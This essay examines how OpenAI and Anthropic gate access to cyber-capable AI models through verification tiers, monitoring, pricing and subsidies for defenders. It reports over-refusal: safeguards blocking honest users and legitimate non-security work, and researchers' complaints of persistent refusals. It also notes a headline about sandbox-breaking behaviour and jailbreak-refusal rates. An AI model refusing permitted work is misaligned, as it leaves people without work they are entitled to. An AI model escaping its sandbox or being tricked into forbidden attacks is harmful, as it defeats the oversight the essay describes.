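OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added tiers for people willing to do more to show that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approval depends on factors that include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

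In August, OpenAI set up two access tiers under Daybreak, its wider programme for cyber defence. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier, but they must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September, individual customers have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

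OpenAI tested how often its models would help with advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or turning several flaws into a working exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main model, completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

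OpenAI started with tighter limits for GPT-6 Astra. The model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and later to customers with Blue access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other Daybreak organisations, and then ordinary paying customers, got the model itself in September. For them it would review code for security but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

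OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, so access varies even among customers who never applied for special access.

Access limits work only as well as the safeguards on the general version. An attacker might prefer to make repeated attempts on a cheap account rather than set up a fake company and apply for restricted access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has separate filters and account monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse.

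### Anthropic's Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which made a model called Claude Mythos Preview available to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside $100 million in credits to cover the programme. (A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word.) In June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

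That month Anthropic also began releasing its most capable model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which redirects high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to a less capable model. Approved customers can use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The last column gives the results of Anthropic's own test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations.

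| Tier | Who can apply | Work it adds | Usual wait | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Anyone | None | None | 0% |
| Defense Access | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | A few days | 8% |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-ins and simulated attacks | A few weeks | 68% |
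| Specialized Access | A few organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Not stated | 67.6%, with no safeguards |

The requirements get stricter from tier to tier. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists an identity check and a subscription for Defense Access. Red Team Access requires a check on the business, phishing-resistant login, and a Team or Enterprise subscription.

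Both companies restrict offensive work mainly by controlling access to the Red tier. Customers with Blue or Defense access can do much more defensive work than the public can, but are still blocked from most attacks. Putting the strictest check at the Red tier seems sensible, but it is hard on independent researchers, because a software company may ignore a reported flaw until somebody shows that it can be exploited. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Red access, while Anthropic doesn't.

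In November, Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks had stopped honest users for no benefit. In the worked example, this is like rejecting a smaller share of honest applicants without admitting more attackers.

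### What money buys

The restricted version, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model, costs the same, as TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports. A customer therefore can't get Fable's blocks removed by paying more per token. Anthropic doesn't seem to be using the blocks to sell a more expensive version, the way railways in Dupuit's account left the roofs off third-class carriages to sell second-class tickets.

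The fall in prices since April matters to small defenders. Suppose the hospital's scan uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. At Mythos Preview's price, it would have cost $3,750, which is more than the hospital would pay. It now costs $1,200. The ransomware gang could easily afford either amount.

Within a tier, customers who spend more can use a model faster. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* shows that approved customers can send 500 requests a minute at first and up to 15,000 as they spend more. OpenAI's approval still determines what kind of work they can do.

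Anthropic's business customers can also buy some of Mythos's results without going through verification. Claude Security, a product for companies on the Enterprise plan, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never instructs the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky, because an attacker can't steer the model toward an exploit. Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary usage.

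This comes close to the menu in which customers sort themselves, because a hospital wants the repairs and a gang wants the exploit. The sorting is imperfect because a list of flaws in widely used software also shows attackers where to strike, so the product depends on customers scanning only code they own. But it lets Anthropic serve many defenders without judging each one's intentions.

Mythos customers also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. Retention should worry criminals more than hospitals, but it also concerns legitimate companies with confidential data. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the records on their own systems while automated monitoring continues. Until then, customers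 who already have an exemption from data retention can keep it.

### Credits for defenders and researchers

The hospital's repairs are worth far more to other people than to the hospital, so there is a good case for subsidising its access. But without some check, the subsidy would also help the gang.

OpenAI provides the largest subsidy. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion, to be used over about six months, to access, training and technical support for defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offered every verified American government body Blue access at half the commercial price. These bodies must still request Red access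 and pay full price for it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. If a dollar's worth of usage costs OpenAI 30 cents to provide (an invented figure), the full $1 billion in credits would cost it $300 million. Some recipients may also become paying customers when their credits run out. A water company could still reasonably accept the credits, but the $1 billion reflects OpenAI's list prices, not how much safer the credits will make the water supply. According to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, applying doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model.

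Anthropic has offered smaller sums to open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. It donated $4 million through Glasswing and in August announced $35 million in credits. In October, Anthropic (2026) started offering open-source projects free, regular scans.

Defenders are now finding flaws faster than they repair them. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500. Punto Informatico reports that a little over 9,300 patches had been released by October. If each patch fixed one flaw, defenders had repaired about 7% of what they had found. This comparison is rough because the flaw count comes from only 33 organisations' reports and many of the flaws are minor. It still suggests that another dollar may do more good paying someone to write and test repairs than buying credit for another scan.

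OpenAI has tried combining the two in a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which experts check the AI's findings and help write the patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 possible flaws in 65 open-source projects, 661 patches, and 458 patches that maintainers accepted.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some AI safety researchers free credits, and OpenAI's programme offered up to $1,000 each in 2025. That would pay for about 540 automated runs of an AI agent at the cost per run that Kapoor and colleagues reported, which is enough for a small study. But credits don't lift restrictions on how a model can be used, so a researcher who wants to know whether Mythos would help someone attack a hospital also needs approval.

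In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to give priority to safety testers in later expansions. A separate access route for people who study models would help, because a record of finding software flaws is a poor test of whether someone does good safety research.

### Giving defenders a head start

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed *differential access*, in which developers give defenders better or earlier access to AI's cyber abilities than attackers get. Developers would promote wide access to the least risky abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access by default to the most dangerous ones, except for a few trusted defenders. Anthropic's arrangement roughly follows this pattern, with code review in the general models, several tiers of approval, and a short list for tests on power grids.

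A head start helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model. Suppose attackers will catch up in six months. A defender who can find and fix 100 serious flaws in that time gains a lot, but one who finds 1,000 and fixes 70 mostly gains a long list of unfixed flaws to keep secret. The second defender would benefit more from extra engineers than from earlier access.

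### Who gets left out

Early access can also help large companies stay ahead, because an approved firm can improve its products and build a record that helps it win the next approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools. It also notes that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous models.

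The companies can fairly reply that it made sense to start with a few large organisations, because flaws in those organisations' software affect everybody and a short list is easier to check. Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to small security firms and individual researchers, and OpenAI reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. This wider access resolves much of the complaint about defensive work, but less of the complaint about Red access. If the companies set a fixed deadline for decisions and published approval rates by company size, outsiders could see whether small applicants are treated fairly.

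Foreign users have a stronger complaint, because the US government helps Anthropic choose who gets Specialized Access. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a while in 2026, and when the government lifted its export controls, Anthropic restored access to some American organisations. OpenAI's subsidies also start in the United States, though it intends to include partner countries.

American companies can check American applicants more easily, and they have to obey American export law. A hospital in Kenya also benefits when an American firm repairs software that both countries use. But nobody in the United States will repair the hospital's own network or the payroll program that only Kenyan hospitals use, and criminals can attack whichever country has the weakest defences. Foreign governments could vouch for their own hospitals and power companies, which would give Anthropic and OpenAI better evidence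 than they could gather from abroad. Some governments would also vouch for their own hackers, so government vouching would suit Defense Access better than Red Team Access.

Letting a seller decide who counts as legitimate is also uncomfortable. OpenAI's approved organisations include defence and law enforcement bodies. People in a country these bodies spy on may see them as attackers, even if Americans see them as defenders, and no identity check can settle that disagreement. A developer could also turn away a rival or a critic and cite security. The published rules contain no evidence that either company has done so, but a criterion as broad as strengthening the "ecosystem" would make it hard to tell.

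A seller is still better placed than anyone else to make the first decision about access. It can see how customers use the model and suspend them within minutes, while a government licence might take months and could favour the government's friends. The case for outside review is stronger when the seller refuses access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who claims to be a security researcher at a large company says that OpenAI's programme rejected them even though they had passed its identity check. They say that Anthropic had approved them instantly, and that OpenAI's support staff told them there was no way to take the matter further.

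One unconfirmed complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but nearly everyone such checks reject will be honest. In the worked example, a check on 10,000 applicants would turn away about 500 honest ones and, on average, 0.9 attackers. If an outside reviewer charged $2,000 per case and cleared 80% of the honest applicants, appeals would cost $100 and recover $800 of lost benefit per original applicant. But the reviewer would have to be hard to fool, because letting back in even one in five of the rejected attackers would cost $900 per original applicant, more than the appeals would recover.
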